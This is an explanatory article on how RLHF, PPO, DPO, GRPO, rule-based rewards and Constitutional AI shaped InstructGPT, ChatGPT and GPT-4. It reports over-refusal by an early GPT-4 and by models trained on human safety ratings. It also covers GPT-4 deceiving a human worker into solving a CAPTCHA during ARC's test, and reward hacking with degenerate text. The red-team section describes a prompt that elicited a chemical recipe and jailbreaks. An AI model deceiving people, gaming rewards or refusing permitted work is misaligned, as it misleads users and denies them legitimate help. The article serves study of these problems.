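|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

This way of getting scores from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

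Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller rejected. That probability is 27 per cent when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher and 73 per cent when it scores 1 point lower, so a clear mistake leads to a much larger correction. The score difference comes to reflect how often people agree on a preference as well as which answer they prefer. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about as often as they would if each picked the better of two answers 84 per cent of the time. At that rate, the loss is lowest when the better answer scores about 1.7 points higher.

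Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted them so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score therefore means, very roughly, that an answer is better than a typical demonstration. However, the labellers only compared answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons give the reward model little basis for scoring a good poem higher than a good recipe.

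#### Learning from a whole ranking

Suppose a labeller ranks four frog stories, A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1, 1.5 and −0.5 (invented figures). The scores put all six pairs of stories in the right order except B and C. The average loss is 0.36, and that pair accounts for 45 per cent of the total loss. The strongest correction lowers C's score.

OpenAI at first treated every pair as a separate training example and shuffled them together. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to 8 of the 36 pairs, so the network could train on the same text eight times in a single pass through the data, which made it overfit. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by putting all pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging their losses, so that each ranking contributes to only one update. This also saves computation, because the network processes each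 answer once rather than once for every pair.

Even then they stopped after one pass, because the model quickly overfitted if they continued. They also left out ties. Christiano and colleagues had kept them, counting each tie as half a vote for each clip, which trains the network to give two equally good clips similar scores.

Stiennon and colleagues tested what such a network learns from people's choices. When they swapped who did what in a summary, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the correct version higher 97 per cent of the time. The model was less reliable when an edit improved a summary by shortening it. Human judges preferred the shorter version 76 per cent of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time. A language model trained against such a reward will tend to write more than readers want.

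#### Why a small model judged a large one

All three sizes of InstructGPT trained against the same reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, which could reach a lower loss but were less stable in training. PPO also needs another network that starts as a copy of the reward model, so the larger size would have added two very large networks to a procedure that already took a lot of compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably and led to equally good results.

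The earlier work on summaries suggests why a larger reward model might add little. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size made it about 1.8 percentage points more accurate, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. Much of the remaining error came from disagreement between the labellers, which a larger model cannot remove.

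### One round of PPO

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. InstructGPT's policy began as a version of GPT-3 already trained on the demonstrations. OpenAI kept an unchanged copy of this starting model for comparison, which brought the number of networks used in training to four.

| Network | Parameters in the largest version | Does it change? | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
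| Policy | 175 billion | Yes | The answer |
| Starting model | 175 billion | No | The original probability of each token |
| Reward model | 6 billion | No | A score for the finished answer |
| Value network | 6 billion | Yes | The reward to expect from the text so far |

#### Prompt, answer and score

A round begins with a customer's prompt, such as the request for a frog story. The policy generates an answer by random sampling, so it can produce a different story each time. Suppose the story has 300 tokens and the reward model scores it 1.5 (the scores and probabilities in this example are invented).

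The program then subtracts the KL penalty. For each token in the story, it divides the policy's probability by the starting model's, takes the logarithm and multiplies it by a coefficient, $\beta$. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 40 per cent and the policy gives it 44 per cent, the logarithm is about 0.1. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so the penalty for this token is 0.002 points. If the logarithm averages 0.1 over the whole story, the penalties add up to 0.6 points and the final reward is 0.9.

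The logarithm is negative for tokens that are less likely under the policy than under the starting model. But the total, averaged over all the answers the policy might write, cannot be negative. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

#### Advantage

Whether 0.9 is a good result depends on the prompt, since almost any answer to an easy request may score well. The value network therefore predicts the reward from the text so far. If it predicted 0.5 before the first word of the story, the story scored 0.4 higher than predicted. PPO uses this difference, called the advantage, instead of the reward.

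Comparing the predictions from one token to the next also shows which parts of the story helped. If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during the sentence where the frog meets Socrates, the tokens in that sentence get most of the credit. Without this step, every token would get equal credit for the single score given at the end.

The value network could share its parameters with the policy to save memory. Stiennon and colleagues kept the two separate because large early updates to the value predictions could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT and started the value network as a copy of the reward model.

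#### The clipped update

PPO now raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. For each token it tries to increase

$$\min\left(qA,\ \text{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $q$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function holds $q$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2.

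If a token has an advantage of 0.4 and a probability of 10 per cent, raising the probability to 11 per cent increases the expression from 0.40 to 0.44. At 12 per cent the expression reaches 0.48, and raising the probability further does not increase it. If the advantage were negative instead, lowering the probability below 8 per cent would bring no further gain.

The limit helps because the advantage is a noisy estimate from a single answer, and a large step in the wrong direction could damage the policy. OpenAI generated 512 answers at a time, split them into eight groups of 64, and updated the policy once per group. After the first update, the policy differed slightly from the one that had written the remaining answers, and clipping kept this difference from growing too large.

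Training ended after about 500 such batches, or 4,000 updates. Each of the roughly 31,000 prompts came up about eight times, and the model wrote a new answer each time. Clipping applies to each batch separately, so a token's probability could still change greatly over the whole run. The KL penalty restrained the total movement away from the starting model.

OpenAI also used PPO for ChatGPT, but it has not published its settings for ChatGPT or GPT-4.

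### The full objective

Over all prompts and answers, InstructGPT's training maximises

$$E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\ln\pi(x)\right]$$

$\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $E$ is an average. In the first term, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the policy's answer. In the second, $x$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8.

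#### The KL penalty

Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering. They also say it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores may be unreliable for very different text.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful continuations. The reward came from a program that recognises positive product reviews. Without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program evidently gave high scores to text full of positive words, whether or not they made a sentence.

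In one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the other part of the objective still kept the model's writing close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in readable prose, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

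A penalty that is too strong is also harmful, because the policy then barely moves from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for $\beta$ and had people rate the answers. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

#### The pretraining text

The second term of the objective is ordinary pretraining. The policy also trained on eight passages from GPT-3's original training text for every answer it wrote. OpenAI added these passages because reinforcement learning alone made the policy worse at some standard tests.

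A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for mixing in pretraining text. When OpenAI raised $\beta$ to 2 on the smallest model, a hundred times its usual value, the scores on two reading tests still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The scores did recover with a $\gamma$ of 20 or more. This is probably because the penalty only compares probabilities on answers to customers' prompts, which contain few exercises like those in the tests, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range. The pretraining and reward terms are on different scales, so the $\gamma$ of 27.8 does not mean that OpenAI considered pretraining 28 times as important as the reward.

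### The ideal policy

If the pretraining term is left out, a short calculation gives the best possible policy. Ziegler and colleagues state the result, which applies to any reward. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The expression $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is almost a probability, but its values for all the answers need not add up to one. Dividing it by their sum, $Z$, corrects this and defines a new policy:

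$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. Under this ideal policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

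Suppose the starting model writes a lively frog story 10 per cent of the time and a dull one 90 per cent, and the reward model scores the lively story one point higher. With $\beta=1$, the lively story's weight grows by a factor of $e$, from 0.10 to 0.27, while the dull story's stays at 0.90, so the lively story's probability rises to 23 per cent. With $\beta=0.2$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, and the probability rises to 94 per cent.

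At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, an advantage of a full point would make the lively story almost certain. Even an advantage of 0.05 points would raise its probability from 10 to 58 per cent, although the reward model would predict that labellers prefer it only 51 per cent of the time. With such a weak penalty, an ideal policy would strongly favour answers that people can hardly tell apart from the alternatives, so small errors in the reward model become important.

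In practice, training falls well short of this ideal. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful text and estimated the highest reward possible at a given distance from the starting model. After 2 million continuations, their policy's reward was still clearly below that maximum, though longer training closed most of the gap. InstructGPT trained on about an eighth as many answers, and the pretraining text mixed into its training limited its reward further.

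The formula also shows how much reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. It multiplies that model's probabilities, so an answer the model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. In practice, training can reinforce an answer only if the policy sometimes writes it, and GPT-3 often continued a request for a story with more requests. Training on demonstrations first meant most of the answers InstructGPT tried were at least attempts at the task.

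### What it cost

Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, and supervised fine-tuning took another 4.9. Together, that is 1.8 per cent of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went into training on the added pretraining text. OpenAI used about 2 million passages. If each filled the 2,048-token context window, they contained 4.2 billion tokens, and training 175 billion parameters on that many tokens would take about 51 petaflop/s-days. That would leave only about 9 for learning from the reward.

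The figures cover only the final version of each model and leave out the labellers' pay. Ouyang and colleagues say the whole project, including data collection and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost. They concluded that, for the tasks their customers wanted, more work of this kind was a better investment than a larger model.

Human labelling had been a large part of the expense from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment cost $25 in computer time and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage. Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries took thousands of hours of labelling, and the reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 days of graphics-processor time.

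### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is awkward to run because it keeps four networks in memory, has to generate every answer token by token, and depends on many settings. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

DPO uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

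$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

Every policy is therefore ideal for some reward, which anyone can calculate from its probabilities and those of the starting model. The term with $Z$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{preferred}})}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

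Minimising this loss trains the language model directly. At the start the two policies are the same and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Predicting a preference of 73 per cent would require the ratio between the two probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. A small change in each token's probability is enough to achieve this, because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

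DPO needs only the policy and the starting model, and its training code is hardly more complicated than that for supervised fine-tuning. But it learns from a fixed collection of answers, most of which an earlier model wrote, so the policy may develop faults during training that no comparison in the collection covers. A reward model can score the policy's new answers, though imperfectly. This also allows training on prompts without any human rankings, like those in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. DPO could not have used those prompts until someone had compared answers to them.

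### What developers use now

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO and similar methods became widely popular among open projects because they are simple and stable, while PPO takes more resources and is harder to get right. Meta also described using DPO for its Llama 3 models, though it has the resources for PPO.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the leading commercial systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, still relied on reinforcement learning with algorithms such as PPO. The researchers work at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, so they know the field well but have no inside knowledge of their competitors' systems.

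A third method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps reinforcement learning but drops the value network, which predicts what score to expect. Instead, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and GRPO uses their average score as the expected score. Each answer's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

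Hou and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on a 9-billion-parameter model, using four answers per prompt. Across five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, the model averaged 50.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 52.3 after PPO and 52.0 after GRPO. The 0.3-point difference gives little reason to choose between the algorithms on quality alone. GRPO has one fewer network to train because it omits PPO's value network, but the researchers found that methods without a value network were less stable.

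They also found that additional computation helps reinforcement learning less than it helps pretraining. Generating four answers to each prompt instead of one usually helped, but going from eight to sixteen added little. Larger policies gained less than smaller ones from the same reward model. The researchers suggest that inaccurate rewards and the training algorithms may be among the causes.

Much recent work has therefore gone into the reward. Shen and colleagues use PPO much as OpenAI did in 2022, but combine several sources of reward. For programming tasks, software runs the policy's code and checks whether it works. For other reasoning tasks, a language model compares the policy's answer with a known correct one. Tasks such as creative writing have no correct answer, so a reward model like InstructGPT's first picks the best of several answers from the supervised model. The policy's reward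 then depends on how its answer compares with that one.

They found that rewards from programs that check answers were the hardest for the policy to exploit, and rewards based on comparison with an answer that another model had judged to be good were the easiest. So they began reinforcement learning with programming, then added mathematics, and later the full range of tasks. This order, together with a more careful choice of prompts, raised their overall test score by 1.1 points over ordinary PPO.

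## Making an assistant: dialogue, refusals and written rules

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the answers its developer rewards, so the developer has to decide what a good answer is. OpenAI's view of what makes a good answer changed with each system.

GPT-3 involved no such decision. It continues a text, and the user has to word the text so that the likely continuation is useful. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much the wording matters in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. They gave GPT-3 standard language exercises with prompts that ended in the word "Answer". When they removed that word, the share of usable responses fell sharply on most of the datasets they tried. OpenAI says on its product page for davinci-002, GPT-3's replacement, that it did not train its base models to follow instructions.

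InstructGPT made such cues unnecessary, but it followed most harmful instructions, because OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first. For ChatGPT, OpenAI wanted a model that could hold a conversation and refuse some requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI also wrote detailed rules about what to refuse and in what style, and let developers add their own instructions.

### The GPT-3.5 models

OpenAI released several models with similar names between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It did not train all of them with RLHF, as many people believe, according to its "Model index for researchers", a web page it has since taken down. The table follows Ye and colleagues' summary of that page.

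| Model | Built from | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3 series) | GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated answers |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | None; base model of the GPT-3.5 series |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated answers |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |
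| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimised for chat |

OpenAI called the supervised method FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". Labellers scored model-written answers for overall quality, and OpenAI fine-tuned on those that scored 7 out of 7, together with demonstrations written by people. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes text-davinci-002 the same way and lists text-davinci-003 as the model trained with PPO.

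FeedME uses human ratings only to select which answers the model learns to imitate. An answer rated 7 is added to the training texts, while one rated 3 is discarded and has no effect on the model. With a reward model, a bad answer also affects training, because PPO makes it less likely.

The confusion probably comes from the name InstructGPT, which OpenAI used both for the RLHF models in its paper and for the supervised models it sold. According to an unofficial Chinese copy of the index on cfanz.cn, the API had a close match for the supervised version of the paper's full-size model, but not for the RLHF version. If the copy is accurate, outsiders who tested "InstructGPT" before text-davinci-003 came out were testing models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

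The GPT-3.5 series also had a different base model from GPT-3. Scrapbox's note *GPT-3.5*, which quotes the index, says the series was trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Some of the differences between GPT-3 and ChatGPT may therefore come from pretraining rather than human ratings.

### ChatGPT's training and its admitted faults

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same three steps as InstructGPT, but started from a GPT-3.5 model and used conversations instead of single instructions. Microsoft, which resold the model, explains in *gpt-35-turbo* that earlier models took text and returned text, while the ChatGPT model takes a conversation and returns a message. The conversation is still a single sequence of tokens, but special markers show where each message begins and who wrote it. After training on many such transcripts, the model predicts an assistant's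 reply where GPT-3 might have continued the user's request.

In the launch post, OpenAI admits that ChatGPT sometimes gives plausible but false answers, and explains why this is hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth, because the reward model only predicted which reply a trainer would prefer. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Demonstrations could also teach it to state facts it did not know.

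One of the post's samples contains such an error. A user shares code in which an error message never appears. ChatGPT suggests that the program never closes a channel, a connection for passing data between parts of the program, and offers a line to close it, but the user's code already has one. The advice is fluent and specific, and a trainer without programming experience could easily have ranked it highly.

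OpenAI lists other faults. ChatGPT could reply that it didn't know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rewording. Its replies kept repeating that OpenAI had trained it. It usually responded to ambiguous requests with a guess at the user's meaning rather than a clarifying question, although in the code sample it did request more context. It also sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI therefore added a separate program, the Moderation API, to warn about or block some unsafe text, and expected it to miss some unsafe text and flag some safe text.

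### System messages

A developer can begin a conversation with GPT-4 with a system message that tells the model how to behave with users. A company that runs a homework site might tell the model to discuss only mathematics and to give hints instead of solutions. Users type their questions as usual, without necessarily seeing this message.

A general model needs such instructions because the right answer depends on the product. OpenAI's example is the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a children's chatbot but may be fine in a story.

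The system message is also part of the token sequence, and GPT-4 gives it special weight only because it was trained to. This makes the system message useful for attacks, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows one written to get around the model's safety training.

### Testing by experts

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to try to make it produce harmful output. Their subjects included cybersecurity, biological risks, international security and the long-term risks of AI. OpenAI needed experts because ordinary labellers can recognise an insult but usually can't judge more technical answers, such as whether a recipe for a dangerous substance would work.

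One expert wrote that a new procedure made it possible to produce a dangerous chemical at home, introduced a version in simple language, and ended the prompt with a colon. An early GPT-4 supplied the steps. The prompt contained no request but made a recipe the most likely continuation, much like a prompt for a base model. OpenAI collected more training data on such cases, and the version released in March 2023 refused.

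Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking what suppliers sold. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found similar compounds for sale. The tester ordered one and received it at home, though the supplier had first asked for a university or laboratory address. The same steps might work for a dangerous compound, and a test of single questions and answers would not reveal that risk.

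The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could earn money, copy itself and avoid being shut down. It gave the model a way to run code and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-4 was ineffective at these things, although during one task it got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC's experiments were preliminary. It did not have the final version of GPT-4, and it did no fine-tuning of its own, which might have improved the model's performance.

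### Rule-based reward models

OpenAI still had to train GPT-4 to avoid the problems that expert testing found. It first told labellers to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. The resulting model still gave harmful advice in some cases where the labellers' instructions had been vague. It had also become too cautious and refused requests it should have answered, which is known as over-refusal. Asked "Where do I find cheap cigarettes?", an early GPT-4 replied that its programming did not allow it to help people obtain illegal or harmful products, although adults can legally buy cigarettes and the user had only asked for cheap ones.

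OpenAI's remedy was the rule-based reward model, which grades answers during PPO. It is a copy of GPT-4 with a written rubric and no training of its own for the task. It receives the policy's answer, the rubric and, optionally, the prompt, and sorts the answer into one of four classes:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, for example an evasive or rambling one
- an answer with disallowed content
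- a safe answer that does not refuse

The reward then depends on the type of request. The program rewards refusals on prompts that ask for something harmful and answers on prompts known to be safe. OpenAI sorted the training prompts beforehand with the Moderation API, GPT-4 and human reviewers. The table uses invented scores to show how this could work for two requests from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

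| Request and answer | Class | Reward model | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to create a bomb: gives steps | Disallowed content | 1.2 | −2 | −0.8 |
| How to create a bomb: rambling refusal | Undesired refusal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| How to create a bomb: brief refusal | Desired refusal | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| Cheap cigarettes: brief refusal | Desired refusal | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Cheap cigarettes: suggests shops | Safe answer | 0.6 | +1 | 1.6 |

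In this example, the reward model alone would give higher scores to the bomb instructions, because they are detailed, and to the refusal to discuss cigarettes, because labellers had learned to reward refusals. The added reward reverses both rankings. A brief refusal gains a point on the bomb prompt and loses a point on the cigarette prompt, so sorting a prompt into the wrong group would train the model to refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

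After this training, GPT-4 refused to explain how to make a bomb. When asked about cigarettes, it suggested discount tobacco shops, duty-free shops, online sellers and Native American reservations, where tobacco is often tax-free. It also said it could not endorse smoking and advised the user to quit.

The rubrics OpenAI used were longer than the four-class example. OpenAI published one with 18 options, labelled A to R. Option A is an apology beginning with "I" and a statement of inability, with no reasons and no mention of safety or policy. OpenAI's sample message begins with "My apologies" rather than "I", but GPT-4 still described it as a simple refusal. A language model evidently applies such rules less strictly than an ordinary program would.

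#### Finding the boundary

A model trained only on obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests can learn to refuse anything containing a suspicious word. OpenAI therefore had its models rewrite harmful prompts into very similar harmless ones and used the rule-based reward models to check that GPT-4 answered them. It also added artificial examples of good refusals to supervised fine-tuning, so that the model would produce some good refusals for PPO to reinforce.

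OpenAI used the rule-based grades alongside the ordinary reward model, so the two could conflict. It rewrote some of the rankings that contradicted the rules and calculated how much weight the grades needed to outweigh the reward model's unwanted preferences.

GPT-4 also helped produce comparison data on accuracy. It answered a prompt, listed any invented claims in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the result, repeating the process up to five times. If it found no more invented claims, OpenAI added the original and corrected answers to the reward model's training data as a pair. This method could only remove errors that GPT-4 was able to detect.

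#### What OpenAI measured

By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5. On sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, it followed OpenAI's policies 29 per cent more often. OpenAI also had both models continue text from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

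The first two figures are relative changes. As a made-up example, if GPT-3.5 complied with 20 of 100 harmful requests, GPT-4 would comply with about 4. OpenAI wrote the policies, collected the difficult prompts and judged the answers, so the results mainly show that GPT-4 came closer to OpenAI's own standard. They also don't isolate the effect of any one change, and neither do OpenAI's other comparisons of these two models.

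OpenAI acknowledged that people could still get around GPT-4's safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks. It had trained the model on rankings from labellers who tried to jailbreak it, which made jailbreaks harder but did not stop them. Fine-tuning changes how a model tends to behave, but the knowledge from pretraining remains. OpenAI also developed and tested the safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view, so they may fail more often in other languages and cultures.

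### Anthropic's Constitutional AI

A few months before GPT-4's release, Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, described a method that relies much more heavily on AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

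The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it. In the new version, the model advises against breaking in because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated the process four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers.

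In the next stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave both answers to another language model, along with a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. If this model assigned a 70 per cent probability to answer A, the comparison entered the training data as a 70 per cent preference for A. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with 135,000 human ones for helpfulness, trained a reward model on all of them and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

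Paid raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and about as helpful. It was also much less evasive than Anthropic's earlier assistant, which had often refused to discuss controversial subjects because raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

This comparison somewhat favours the new method. The raters who supplied the older human labels chose the less harmful answer, while Anthropic told the raters in the final test to prefer answers that explained an objection over equally harmless evasive ones. The human-label model was therefore trained to a different standard from the one used to judge it. Human ratings collected under the new instructions might have closed part of the gap.

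Too much training on AI feedback made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing between replies, its preferences became too extreme, so they limited the probability it gave each reply to between 40 and 60 per cent.

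The method has the advantage that people can read its principles. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) identifies this as one of the method's main differences from RLHF, where the values are implicit in a large collection of ratings. But someone still has to choose the principles, and Bai and colleagues say they picked theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes.

### From rubrics to rule-based rewards

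OpenAI's rules leave a model less discretion than Anthropic's principles. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain how OpenAI later developed the approach. They had found that language models are better at answering narrow questions than at applying a long policy all at once, so they broke the policy into true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language".

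A grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ determine how much each statement adds or subtracts. To find them, the researchers used artificial answers of known quality, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with the forbidden content. For each pair they minimised

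$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}\right)$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model gives a polite refusal 0.2 points and a judgmental one 0.4, and that the weights are 1 for refusing and −1.5 for judgmental language. If the grader gives the polite response a 0.99 probability of being a refusal and a 0.02 probability of being judgmental, its total is 0.2 + 0.99 − 0.03 = 1.16. For the judgmental refusal, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.90, and the total is 0.03. The polite refusal now leads by 1.13 points, and the loss is zero. There are only around 20 weights for each type of response, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes.

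The team needed 518 answers labelled by people to tune the grader's prompts. The grader also had to be large. The smallest model judged 43.8 per cent of the statements correctly, worse than a coin flip, while the biggest judged 93.6 per cent correctly.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Researchers on the team rated the answers without knowing which version produced each one.

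| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human safety ratings made the model refuse about one safe request in seven. An earlier version refused every safe request in the team's evaluation, because the annotators had provided too few examples of bad refusals for the reward model to learn that refusing could be wrong. The instructions given to annotators also had gaps. On questions about self-harm, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries.

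The rules greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model trained with them was less safe than the one trained on human ratings. Both were tested on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier, classified 95.2 per cent of the rule-trained model's answers as safe, compared with 98.8 per cent for the model trained on human ratings. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because of a combined score that gives safety and willingness to answer equal importance. Equal weighting may suit a request to "kill a Python process", which only means stopping a program, but a developer would weigh the two differently for questions about weapons.

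### The Model Spec

Rubrics for a grader are internal documents, but in 2024 OpenAI began publishing the Model Spec, a general description of how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI invites other developers and researchers to reuse and adapt the text.

The main device in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a chain of command for settling conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Some of OpenAI's rules are absolute, while others are defaults that people can change. The *Model Spec* says that the company wants to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an absolute rule blocks requests for help with a bomb. But a user who asks the model to make fun of them can usually override the default against abuse.

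Another example shows how far OpenAI's standard has moved since GPT-4. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model instead stresses that the user must justify the business ethically. GPT-4's improved answer about cheap cigarettes, which begins and ends with a warning, would fit this standard rather poorly.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi notes that the first version of the Model Spec placed its rules above and outside the chain of command, while the second put them inside it. The post also criticises the examples because they often have an obvious right answer, so readers cannot tell where the line is. OpenAI says in 2026 that it usually picks prompts near an important boundary. The tobacco case is easy for a person, but an early GPT-4 refused a milder question.

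#### Teaching a model the rules

GPT-4 learned from grades based on written rules, without having to learn the text of the rules. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A model first receives the relevant safety rules in its prompt and writes reasoning that applies them, followed by an answer. OpenAI then fine-tunes on the reasoning and answer with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn their content. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with a grader that can consult the rules.

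This can help with unfamiliar cases, because the model can reason from a rule instead of relying on similarity to past examples. But the model can also misapply the rule or reason its way to an exception. OpenAI calls the technique helpful but not a complete solution.

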